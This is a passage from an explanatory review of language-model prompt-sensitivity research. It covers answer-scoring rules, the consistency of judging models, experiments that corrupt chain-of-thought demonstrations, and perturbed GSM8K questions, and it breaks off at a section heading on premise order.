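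In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) show how poorly a prompt can fit the rule used to score its answers. They audited open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five prompts on each of five benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, four of the prompts led to a short answer, and the fifth asked the model to think step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line.

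Karmakar and Chatterjee's standard rule looked for an option letter at the start of the reply and, failing that, for a letter alone on a line. With the fifth prompt, replies tended to open with words such as "The" or "Looking" and give the answer inside a sentence. The rule marked these replies wrong even when the answer was correct. Karmakar and Chatterjee then tried two fixes on the same replies. The first searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second added "Final answer:" to the end of the reply and made the model produce one letter.

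| Model | Average of the other four prompts | Steps, standard rule | Steps, text search | Steps, added final letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

With the standard rule, all five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The text search recovered 94% of the loss on average, and the added letter recovered 103%. The text search is stronger evidence that the models had mostly answered correctly, because it changed only the scoring. The added letter gave the models another chance to answer, and they could use the question as well as their own reasoning.

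Under the standard rule alone, written steps appeared to lower these models' scores by 65 points on average. With the second repair, steps raised scores by about 1 point, in line with the small gains that Sprague and colleagues found outside maths and symbolic tasks.

The text search was unreliable. Qwen 2.5 7B sometimes repeated a letter until it reached the 256-token limit, and the search picked up one of the early repeats. The two repairs therefore gave scores 19 points apart for the same replies. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports similar disagreements among rules for scoring reasoning models' answers. In one example, one rule took an answer from the model's thinking, before its final reply. Another took the last capital letter, "C", which was a unit of measurement in the text of the chosen option.

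Karmakar and Chatterjee also measured the spread over the four short-answer prompts. On ARC-Challenge, it ranged from 4.6 points for Phi-4-mini to 56.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Across ten models, they found no reliable relation between model size and spread. But the largest spread may be another marking failure. They used the standard rule to score these replies too, and limited them to 32 tokens, which leaves a model trained to reason at length little room to reach an answer.

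### Twelve templates and a judging model

Hua and colleagues asked how much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work came from marking. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) and three closed ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). There were six benchmarks:

- ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond, which are multiple-choice science tests.
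- NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories.
- MATH, a set of competition problems.
- SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

Each benchmark had twelve prompt templates. For the multiple-choice tests, the templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format. One specified the answer format "I have chosen option [choice]", and another numbered the options and ended with "Response:".

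The researchers scored every benchmark except SimpleQA conventionally, using likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice tests and pattern matching for NarrativeQA and MATH. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the written replies on all six benchmarks. They instructed it to ignore any explanation and compare only the final answer with the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% (the score expected from guessing) to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judging model scored the answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The simplest explanation is that Gemma-2 could answer the questions under every template, but some templates made likelihood scoring inaccurate.

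The models' rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings under different templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | one open, three closed | 0.59 | 0.87 |
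| MATH | all seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The improvement on GPQA Diamond was large, but with a correlation of 0.50, the order of the four models still often changed with the template. Including the closed models raises the correlation to 0.90. That is a less demanding test, because small changes in score cannot reorder models whose scores are far apart.

MATH was stable under both methods. Its pattern-matching rule simplified expressions algebraically, so it recognised equivalent forms of an answer. Hua and colleagues conclude that rules can work well if they are good enough. The MATH templates also made much milder changes to the prompt, varying labels such as "Problem" and "Solution" and the choice of solved examples. Those examples showed the model how to present its answer. The milder changes and the examples may also partly explain the low sensitivity.

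Newer models don't fully explain the low sensitivity either, because changing the scoring method also reduced it in an older model. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, had a standard deviation of 14.1 points under conventional scoring and 1.8 with the judging model, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

On the multiple-choice tests, the two scoring methods assessed different outputs. Likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities before it has written anything, while the judging model scored written replies, which could include some working. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write. Users would still benefit, since they read written replies, but the improvement would not show that every low likelihood score was a marking error.

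Sclar and colleagues ranked the options by probability in their layout experiments, which may explain some of their very large spreads. But many of their models had no instruction tuning, and Hua and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned ones, so the reduction may not fully carry over.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues checked the judging model by having three students mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The students marked Gemma-2's replies on the multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1 mini's on the rest. Hua and colleagues take the results as evidence that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness, but the results by benchmark are more mixed.

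| Benchmark | Questions with the same verdict under all twelve templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

27% of the questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. On GPQA Diamond, the share was almost half. Rigid marking cannot explain these changes, because human markers can recognise an answer in any form. Gemma-2's average score on ARC-Challenge barely moved between templates, yet its answers to 7 of the 50 sampled questions changed between right and wrong.

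Agreement across all twelve templates is a strict standard, though, because one different verdict breaks it. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and it was 0.67 for GPQA Diamond. Chance disagreement between two right-or-wrong verdicts cannot exceed 50%, so a kappa of 0.67 means that two randomly chosen templates disagreed on at most (1 − 0.67) × 50%, or 16.5%, of the questions. When a user switches from one template to another, the share of verdicts that change will therefore be far below the 48%.

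Faghih and colleagues also found steady averages but unstable answers when they reworded the questions themselves. Accuracy typically changed by 5 points or less, but up to 47% of sets of equivalent questions received conflicting results.

Their GSM8K results also suggest that better marking does not remove every change in the average score. All 13 models scored lower on average across the paraphrases than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, even though the marking treated different forms of the same number as equal. Imperfect paraphrases could account for some of this drop. People who checked a sample agreed that the original and the paraphrase asked exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

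### Judging models have prompts too

A judging model's verdicts may also depend on the wording of its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judging models on 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO".

A judge may give different answers to the same prompt, so the study also repeated each instruction word for word. The effect of rewording is the agreement between identical repeats minus the agreement between the two wordings. For example, Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 79.2% when it was reworded, a drop of 20.6 points. The table gives the averages, leaving out judges that gave the same answer to identical repeats less than 90% of the time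 on a task.

| Judging task | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Several of the judges come from the same company and may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a drop of more than 2 points only for coherence and factual accuracy. They chose 2 points as the threshold for practical importance after seeing the first judge's results. Much of the drop for coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. Collapsing the ratings to "high" and "low" reduced the drop to 7.4 points.

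Bellibatlu and colleagues counted an unreadable verdict as a disagreement, so a change of format could look like a change of judgement. This rule cannot explain the coherence result, because fewer than 1% of the coherence verdicts were unreadable for any judge. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a judge that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself.

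*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied two OpenAI models as judges choosing between pairs of responses. Over 50 repeats of each comparison, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. Turning off random sampling reduced this to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Switching to an equivalent judging prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The sample was small and deliberately made up of close pairs, and each majority came from only 20 verdicts, so some of the five changes could be due to chance.

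These judging tasks are harder than the one in Hua and colleagues' study, where the judge was given the correct answer. That study also used the same judging prompt for all twelve templates, so a badly worded judging prompt would probably have shifted all the scores together and left the differences between templates small. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge changed each model's ARC-Challenge average by at most 1 point.

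The judge was less reliable on NarrativeQA, where answers are free text. Its agreement with the students' majority verdict was 0.67, compared with 0.98 on ARC-Challenge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students agreed with one another at only 0.69 on NarrativeQA, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a right answer.

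## Experiments that corrupt the demonstrations

An accurately scored test can show that worked examples raise a model's accuracy, but not which part of the examples is responsible. To find out, researchers corrupt one part at a time. They mislabel the examples, break the logic of the steps, change the subject or shuffle the order, then measure how much of the gain remains. If the demonstrations teach the model how to reason, bad reasoning in them should lower accuracy a lot.

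### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, used demonstrations that consist of an input and its label, with no steps in between. They put 16 of these in the prompt, then replaced each label with one drawn at random from the permitted labels. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on classification and multiple-choice tasks only. Nearly all the models lost 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

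When labels are chosen at random from two options, about half the examples keep a correct one by chance, which may be enough to learn from. Min and colleagues therefore also tried labels that were always wrong. In three of four tests, the models kept between 92% and 100% of the gain from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, the score fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no demonstrations.

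Other changes usually did more damage. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. Prompts with only inputs or only labels worked about as well as prompts with no demonstrations. The models seem to have used the demonstrations to pick up what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how to lay out a reply, but to have learned the link between input and answer in training.

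The averages hide some exceptions. On a set of financial sentences, random labels lowered one model's score by almost 14 points, and Min and colleagues cite later work by Kim and colleagues in which reversed labels substantially lowered classification scores. The result also doesn't carry over directly to chain-of-thought prompts. A model can learn during pretraining what a positive review looks like, but a worked solution contains a method as well as an answer.

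### Equations, dots and misplaced steps

Wei and colleagues had already run controls on chain-of-thought demonstrations, each replacing the rationale with something that kept only one of its features. The table gives accuracy for LaMDA 137B on four sets of word problems, of which GSM8K is the hardest.

| What comes with the answer | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct prompt) | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
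| Full rationale | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| Equation only | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Row of dots | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Rationale after the answer | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |

The equation-only prompt tests whether chain of thought helps only because the model writes down an equation. Writing the equation explains most of the gain on SVAMP and ASDiv but none of it on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K problems are too complicated to turn straight into an equation.

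Their example is a player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20, which makes 9 in total. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The equation confuses minutes with points, as their explanation would predict, but its left side happens to equal 9, so the wrong answer came from the arithmetic. Some of the loss on GSM8K may therefore come from having to evaluate a long expression in a single step, which would fit Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps help mainly with execution.

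In the dots prompt, the model wrote one dot for each character of the equation. This gave it extra tokens, and so extra computation, without any content. Accuracy stayed at the baseline, so extra computation alone was not enough to improve accuracy in these models. The control is limited because the dots gave the model less computation than a full rationale, which is longer than an equation, and because these models had not been trained to use filler tokens.

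Putting the rationale after the answer tests whether the steps activate knowledge, and also whether reading a method is enough to raise accuracy. The prompt still contains all eight worked solutions, which the model can read before it answers. When the task was to join the last letters of two words, where the rationale spells out the whole procedure, LaMDA scored 77.5% with the steps first and 0% with the steps last. The demonstrations helped only when they led the model to write its own steps before answering.

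Wei and colleagues also tested whether the gain depended on who wrote the rationales. Two of the paper's other authors wrote their own for the same eight problems, and the original writer produced a terser set. Three more sets of examples came from GSM8K's training data, with solutions written by crowd workers. LaMDA's GSM8K accuracy ranged from 11.1% with the terse set to 17.6% with one author's. Every set clearly beat direct prompting, so the gain did not come from a single writing style.

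Accuracy on some tasks still depended on who wrote the rationales. On the coin-flipping task, the three writers' rationales gave 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%. The scores for the weakest set also had a standard deviation of 11 points across different orders of the demonstrations, so written steps do not always remove the order effect on yes-or-no tasks. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two writers could not produce a rationale that worked, but the model solved the task perfectly with the third writer's rationale. These differences are hard to explain if a rationale only signals that the model should write steps, because all three writers' rationales did that.

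### Invalid, incoherent and irrelevant steps

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on rationales, which separated three properties. A step is valid if it follows from what came before and helps answer the question. A rationale is coherent if no step depends on a later one, and relevant if it uses the question's numbers and subject matter.

They edited all eight maths demonstrations and tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The table paraphrases each version.

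| Version | Steps in the demonstration | Answer shown | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 39 | 15.4% |
| Valid | They had 32 + 42 = 74 in total. After eating 35, they had 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 | 48.5% |
| Invalid | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. Since 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39 left. | 39 | 39.5% |
| Incoherent | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left. Leah began with 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister with 35, which made 42. | 39 | 23.1% |
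| Irrelevant | Patricia wants 31 inches of hair after donating 19, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50. She has 29, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21. | 21 | 11.0% |

The invalid version makes no sense as a solution, because the 6 isn't derived from anything and the difference between the sisters has no bearing on the question. Yet it did far better than the story about Patricia's hair, which correctly solves a different problem. Demonstrations could still help when their logic was invalid, but those with irrelevant steps did worse than those with no steps.

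Wang and colleagues also damaged the numbers and the words separately.

| Property removed | From the numbers only | From the words only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 35.8% | 25.8% | 23.1% |
| Relevance | 27.5% | 32.8% | 11.0% |

Scrambling the order of the words hurt performance nearly as much as scrambling everything. Irrelevant numbers hurt more than irrelevant words, and using both was much worse than using either alone.

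Changing the numbers also changes the final answer, which partly confounds the comparison between invalid and irrelevant steps. The chocolates question, for example, is given the wrong answer, 21. The invalid set mostly keeps the right answers, although one of its eight demonstrations gives 37 golf balls instead of 33. Some of the damage from irrelevant numbers may therefore come from pairing questions with wrong answers. However, foreign words lower the score by 16 points even though they leave the answers intact.

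### How much of the gain survives

Wang and colleagues report that prompts with invalid reasoning achieve 80–90% of the performance of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, they score 39.5% against 48.5%, a ratio of 81%. But direct prompting, which uses no rationales, already scores 15.4%. Invalid reasoning therefore keeps (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4), or 73%, of the gain over direct prompting. Incoherent rationales keep 23% of that gain, and irrelevant ones keep none.

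The missing 27% is a real effect. The model got 196 problems right with only one of the two sets of demonstrations, 134 with the valid set and 62 with the invalid set. Wang and colleagues take the 62 as a sign that validity has no strong connection with the quality of the output, but a split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if validity made no difference.

With Kojima and colleagues' trigger phrase alone, the same model had scored 40.7%, almost the same as with the invalid demonstrations here. The two studies used different problem samples and prompts, so the match may be partly luck. It fits a mixed explanation, in which a request for steps brings out most of the ability and sound examples add a little more, which may be the part lost when the demonstrations are invalid.

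Results for other models support this reading, and the last one is the most informative.

| Model | Direct | Valid | Invalid | Incoherent | Irrelevant | Gain kept with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 16.4% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 92% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 64.5% | 101% |

Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM whose instruction tuning included arithmetic and factual questions answered step by step. No version of the demonstrations lowered its GSM8K score. Even the irrelevant story about hair worked as well as a correct solution, whereas PaLM lost nearly all its gain with the same irrelevant demonstrations. Once training had covered the task and the format, the content of the rationales hardly mattered, although the model still needed a prompt that led it to write steps.

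The pattern is less extreme on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining facts. Flan-PaLM scored 56.9 for word overlap with the correct answer when the rationales were valid, and between 49.3 and 54.0 when they were damaged. With so few questions, each drop could be due to chance, but all seven kinds of damage lowered the score.

### Wrong equations and wrong facts

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided rationales differently, into symbols, patterns and text. Symbols are the items that the model reasons about, such as numbers or the names of athletes. Patterns are the structures that combine them, such as equations. Text is everything else. The table shows their results for PaLM 62B on GSM8K and three smaller tasks: judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, working out a date, and sorting numbers.

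| Rationale in the demonstrations | GSM8K | Sport | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct prompt) | 10.1% | 71.1% | 31.6% | 46.0% |
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 93.7% | 45.2% | 60.6% |
| Placeholders instead of symbols | 25.7% | 92.1% | 37.4% | 61.8% |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4% | 46.0% | 44.8% | 64.8% |
| Pattern removed | 21.5% | 79.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| Pattern only | 10.0% | 74.1% | 33.5% | – |

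Demonstrations with wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by only 3 points, and false dates did almost no harm. Equations without text gave no gain on GSM8K, as Wei and colleagues had found with another model. In one problem, a crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years, and the model must find its growth in 13 years. The text in ordinary demonstrations helped PaLM find the intermediate quantity, 2 inches a year, and reach 26. After equation-only demonstrations, it wrote 8 × 13 = 104.

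The exception is the sports task, where PaLM scored 46.0% with wrong rationales, slightly worse than guessing and 25 points worse than with no rationale. An ordinary rationale says that Jamal Murray is a basketball player and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball, so the sentence about him is plausible. The wrong version assigns the activity to another sport, such as soccer. If the answer stays the same, the demonstration shows that a sentence is plausible when the sports don't match, the reverse of the real rule. A false step in this task also breaks the rule that leads to the answer, whereas an arithmetic error in a word problem leaves the method visible.

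Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also rewrote correct rationales in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "With 5 toys, Shawn started." GSM8K accuracy fell by 4 points, but the entire gain disappeared on the sport and date tasks. The facts and logic had not changed, so this loss fits the imitation account, under which prompts should work less well when they depart from common text. Alternatively, the loss may occur because the unusual order makes the model name the activity or result before the information it depends on.

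Wang and colleagues object that many of these altered rationales are not really wrong. For example, Shawn has 5.5 toys in both the question and the rationale, so the reasoning still holds. This objection applies to the changes of symbol, but not to the equations and sports facts, which were false.

### Invalid logic on harder tasks

Critics said the early results covered too few tasks and that these were too easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* by testing on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average person. They wrote three invalid rationales for each task, all ending in the right answer. In one, "not not True" was reduced to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. They wrote each rationale once, with no tuning.

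They could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex. Averaged over the tasks, valid rationales did best, invalid ones did almost as well, and direct prompting did worst. The ranking varied widely from task to task. Codex almost always produced an answer with every type of prompt, so missing answers do not explain the result.

However, the invalid prompts kept much useful content. The one about "not not True" still opens with "Let's think step by step" and gives the correct order for evaluating the operators. That opening phrase can produce large gains by itself, so the experiment shows less about the demonstrations than it seems to. A prompt with the phrase and no demonstrations would have been a useful comparison.

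Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the published rationales for three of the tasks, which other researchers had been using as valid. One gave (−61) × (−3) as 123 instead of 183, another put a walker at the wrong position, and the third misspelled a name. The original writers accepted all three corrections. Those prompts had evidently worked despite the small errors, and "valid" demonstrations in other studies may contain some too.

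### Sound steps from another task

Kojima and colleagues tested the effect of relevance by using correct step-by-step demonstrations from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, to prompt models on two sets of maths problems. AQUA-RAT is also multiple choice, while MultiArith problems have numerical answers.

| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, no demonstrations | 22.4% | 17.7% |
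| Step-by-step demonstrations from CommonsenseQA | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| Trigger phrase, no demonstrations | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Step-by-step demonstrations from the matching kind of task | 39.0% | 88.2% |

The commonsense examples gave 57% of the gain from matching ones on AQUA-RAT, which shares their multiple-choice format, but only 13% on MultiArith, which doesn't. Kojima and colleagues conclude that the model uses demonstrations mainly to infer the answer format. That is plausible, but the two maths sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish it.

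Prompting with the mismatched examples also scored 52 points lower on MultiArith than prompting with the trigger phrase. The model could already solve most of those problems when asked for steps, so the examples must have made it worse at them. This fits poorly with a simple elicitation account, in which any sign that steps are wanted is enough, because the steps also have to suit the problem.

### Mistakes labelled as mistakes

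Wrong reasoning in a prompt can even help if it is labelled as wrong. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo four demonstrations, each with a correct explanation followed by one labelled "Wrong Explanation". They generated the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct ones. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle.

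The type of mistake made little difference on GSM8K. Five kinds of wrong explanation, following Wang and colleagues' categories, gave scores between 76.0% and 80.2%. Explanations with irrelevant words gave the highest score, although they had been damaging when presented as correct, so a label can change the effect of the same kind of text.

A correct explanation always accompanied the invalid steps, so this result does not show that invalid steps are harmless on their own. The model also may not have learned which mistakes to avoid, since very different mistakes helped about equally. Adding the invalid explanation also makes the prompt longer and marks the other explanation as correct, and either change might have helped. Adding a second correct explanation instead would separate these possibilities.

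A follow-up on GSM8K, *No Need for Explanations* (2025), showed models right and wrong answers side by side, with or without explanations of the errors. Four annotators then graded the models' reasoning from 0 to 2. The average scores with and without explanations were within 0.03 of each other, so explaining the errors added almost nothing.

### False steps on unfamiliar tasks

The strongest evidence that corrupting demonstrations hurts performance comes from *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark adds irrelevant or inaccurate sentences to otherwise correct rationales and leaves the questions and answers unchanged. An irrelevant sentence might list the world's oceans in the middle of a sum. An inaccurate one might state that 5 + 9 = 14 in a base-9 problem, where the only digits are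 0 to 8.

The tasks are less familiar than school word problems and include addition in base 9 and base 11, translating commands into sequences of moves, and working out family relationships. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy with three demonstrations, averaged over three noise levels.

| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Irrelevant additions | Inaccurate additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2% | 46.4% | 32.1% | 13.1% |
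| Base-11 addition | 5.5% | 23.9% | 14.5% | 8.1% |
| Commands to moves | 8.8% | 32.7% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| Family relationships | 40.0% | 45.7% | 42.7% | 32.8% |

The base 9 results show that GPT-3.5 was using the content of the steps in the demonstrations. Adding false sentences left only 15% of the gain from clean demonstrations. At the highest noise level, with six false sentences among eight correct ones, accuracy was 6.0%, below the score with no demonstrations. Going from one demonstration to five raised accuracy from 24.8% to 50.5% when the demonstrations were clean, but lowered it from 11.3% to 5.7% when they had the most false sentences.

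Zhou and colleagues also swapped the rationales among the three demonstrations, so that each question had a correct solution to a different sum. Base-9 accuracy fell only to 34.5%. The teaching account predicts this result, because every rationale still showed how to carry in base 9.

One clean demonstration repaired much of the damage. The model used it as a guide to rewrite the noisy demonstrations, then answered several times and took a vote, which raised base-9 accuracy with inaccurate additions from 13.1% to 53.7%. Voting alone explains only a small part of this gain, since a standard voting method without the clean demonstration reached 18.5%.

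### Why the results conflict

The errors in Wang and colleagues' invalid rationales gave the model little to copy. The rationales used the question's numbers, followed a sensible order and contained correct sums. Each of the eight went wrong differently, so they shared no false method. The irrelevant rationales did share a simple one, which was to ignore the question and write about something else. The false sums in base 9 and the swapped sports also each repeated one kind of error. Whether the errors were consistent may be the most important difference between the studies. Giving every GSM8K demonstration the same wrong rule would test this.

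The effect of corrupted demonstrations also depends on how familiar the model is with the task. Text-davinci-002 could already solve many GSM8K problems without demonstrations, so it had an existing ability that could offset bad examples. GPT-3.5 could do only 7.2% of the base-9 sums without demonstrations, so almost everything it achieved depended on the examples. Flan-PaLM was at the other extreme of familiarity, having been trained on the kind of task tested. Familiarity does not fully protect a model, however. On family relationships, false steps lowered performance below the score with no demonstrations, even though the model already had some ability there.

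General strength protects a model less than the comparison of text-davinci-002 with its successor suggests. Gemini-Pro was the strongest model that Zhou and colleagues tested, and it lost the most accuracy. Clean demonstrations raised its accuracy on base-9 addition from 12.7% to 88.0%, and a medium amount of false material cut that by 66.8 points. Llama 2 70B lost at most 2.2 points, but only because it had gained almost nothing from the clean examples. A model that can learn more from its prompt has more accuracy to lose when the prompt is wrong, unless it can already do the task without demonstrations.

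Later work partly supports this explanation. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compared correct demonstrations with ones that had either a false rationale or a false answer. With four or five demonstrations, accuracy was nearly the same for all three, which the paper attributes to knowledge from pretraining. However, the probabilities the models gave to their output fluctuated more with the false demonstrations, so the errors had some effect even though accuracy barely changed.

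*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found a similar tolerance for errors when it used worked solutions to fine-tune a model instead of putting them in the prompt. Corrupting 70% of the digits in the solutions lowered average accuracy by only 4.3 points, to 62%. Corrupting every digit lowered it to 2.7%, so the model needed some correct content, despite the claim in the paper's full title that structure, not content, is what matters. Errors may do little harm as long as enough correct material remains to show the method.

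The base-9 results also bear on the dispute between elicitation and imitation. The clean rationales taught unfamiliar rules by listing the permitted digits and showing how to carry, and Gemini-Pro then got 88% of new sums right. Base-9 addition is rare in ordinary text but does appear in textbooks, so the examples may partly have helped the model recall something from training. Even so, a model that could only reproduce common worked solutions should not have improved by 75 points.

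### The steps that the model writes

Invalid demonstrations in the prompt work almost as well as valid ones. This does not show that the model's own reasoning steps are invalid or have no effect on its answer, because the demonstrations and the model's output are different texts.

Wang and colleagues read what text-davinci-002 wrote after the invalid demonstrations. When its answer was right, it had almost always used valid steps to reach it. Its mistakes resembled the ones it made after valid demonstrations. Among 20 problems that it got wrong only with the invalid set, 45% of the errors were misunderstandings of the question, 35% missing steps and 20% wrong calculations. Among 20 that it got wrong only with the valid set, the figures were 55%, 25% and 20%.

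The model did copy other faults. When the demonstrations were fully irrelevant, it wrote irrelevant rationales in 15 of 20 cases checked, often about recurring subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. When the wording of the demonstrations was out of order, so was the model's in 14 of 20 cases. Accuracy was low in both conditions. Across these experiments, performance depended more on whether the prompt led the model to reason well than on the quality of the reasoning in the prompt.

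The model's success with invalid demonstrations can also be seen as a failure to follow the prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that if the task was to continue the pattern and write invalid steps, the model did not do it. It relied on what it had already learned, which helps when the examples contain mistakes but hurts when they contain unusual rules that the user wants it to follow.

A correct answer can still appear with sound steps without depending on them, since the model might compute the answer early and then write a correct derivation to fit it. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy fell to the direct-prompting level when the answer had to come before the steps, which makes this unlikely as a general explanation. A more direct test is to leave the demonstrations unchanged, insert an error into the model's own chain of thought, and see whether the answer changes.

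## Noise in the question and in the model's own steps

Faults can also occur outside the demonstrations. A question may contain typos, facts in an awkward order or irrelevant details, and a solution can go wrong partway through. Researchers have deliberately introduced all of these faults, mostly into GSM8K problems, and measured how much accuracy falls.

### One problem, changed in three ways

The table is based on a problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The detail about the small kiwis comes from that paper, and the other changes are invented.

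| Change | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? | 190 |
| Same problem, new name and order | On Sunday, Sofia picks double the number of kiwis she picked on Friday. She picked 58 on Saturday and 44 on Friday. How many kiwis does she have? | 190 |
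| Irrelevant detail | The original, but five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average" | 190 |
| Harder: larger numbers | The original, with 444 and 578 instead of 44 and 58 | 1,910 |
| Harder: extra clause | The original, but Oliver then gives half of all his kiwis to a neighbour | 95 |

The meaning of a lower score depends on how the question was changed. Changing a name or the order leaves the problem the same, so a consistent loss is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. Adding an irrelevant detail doesn't change the answer, but the solver has to work out that the detail is irrelevant. Larger numbers and extra clauses make the problem harder, so any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them.

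In all three cases, a fall in accuracy shows that the model's answers depend on the feature that changed. It doesn't rule out reasoning, because people might also make more mistakes after the same change. Human error rates on the same items would help to settle that, but the experiments below compare models only with other models or with themselves.

### Typing errors and new names

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report that Gan and colleagues (2024) found that single-character typing errors lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%. The title of Gan and colleagues' paper calls these errors adversarial, meaning they were chosen to do damage, so ordinary typos would probably lower accuracy by less. Aravindan and Kejriwal also cite a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues, in which many models handled spelling mistakes, badly scanned text and synonyms surprisingly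 well.

How well a model handles typing errors seems to depend on its training text. In one cited study, models trained only on clean text gave unpredictable output after a single wrong character. Large language models usually cope with typing errors, perhaps because they learn from web text that is full of them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of names by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filling in each template 50 times. When they changed only the names, scores varied from one set to the next, but a model's score on the original problems was usually near the middle of the range, so new names caused little overall loss.

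### The order of the premises

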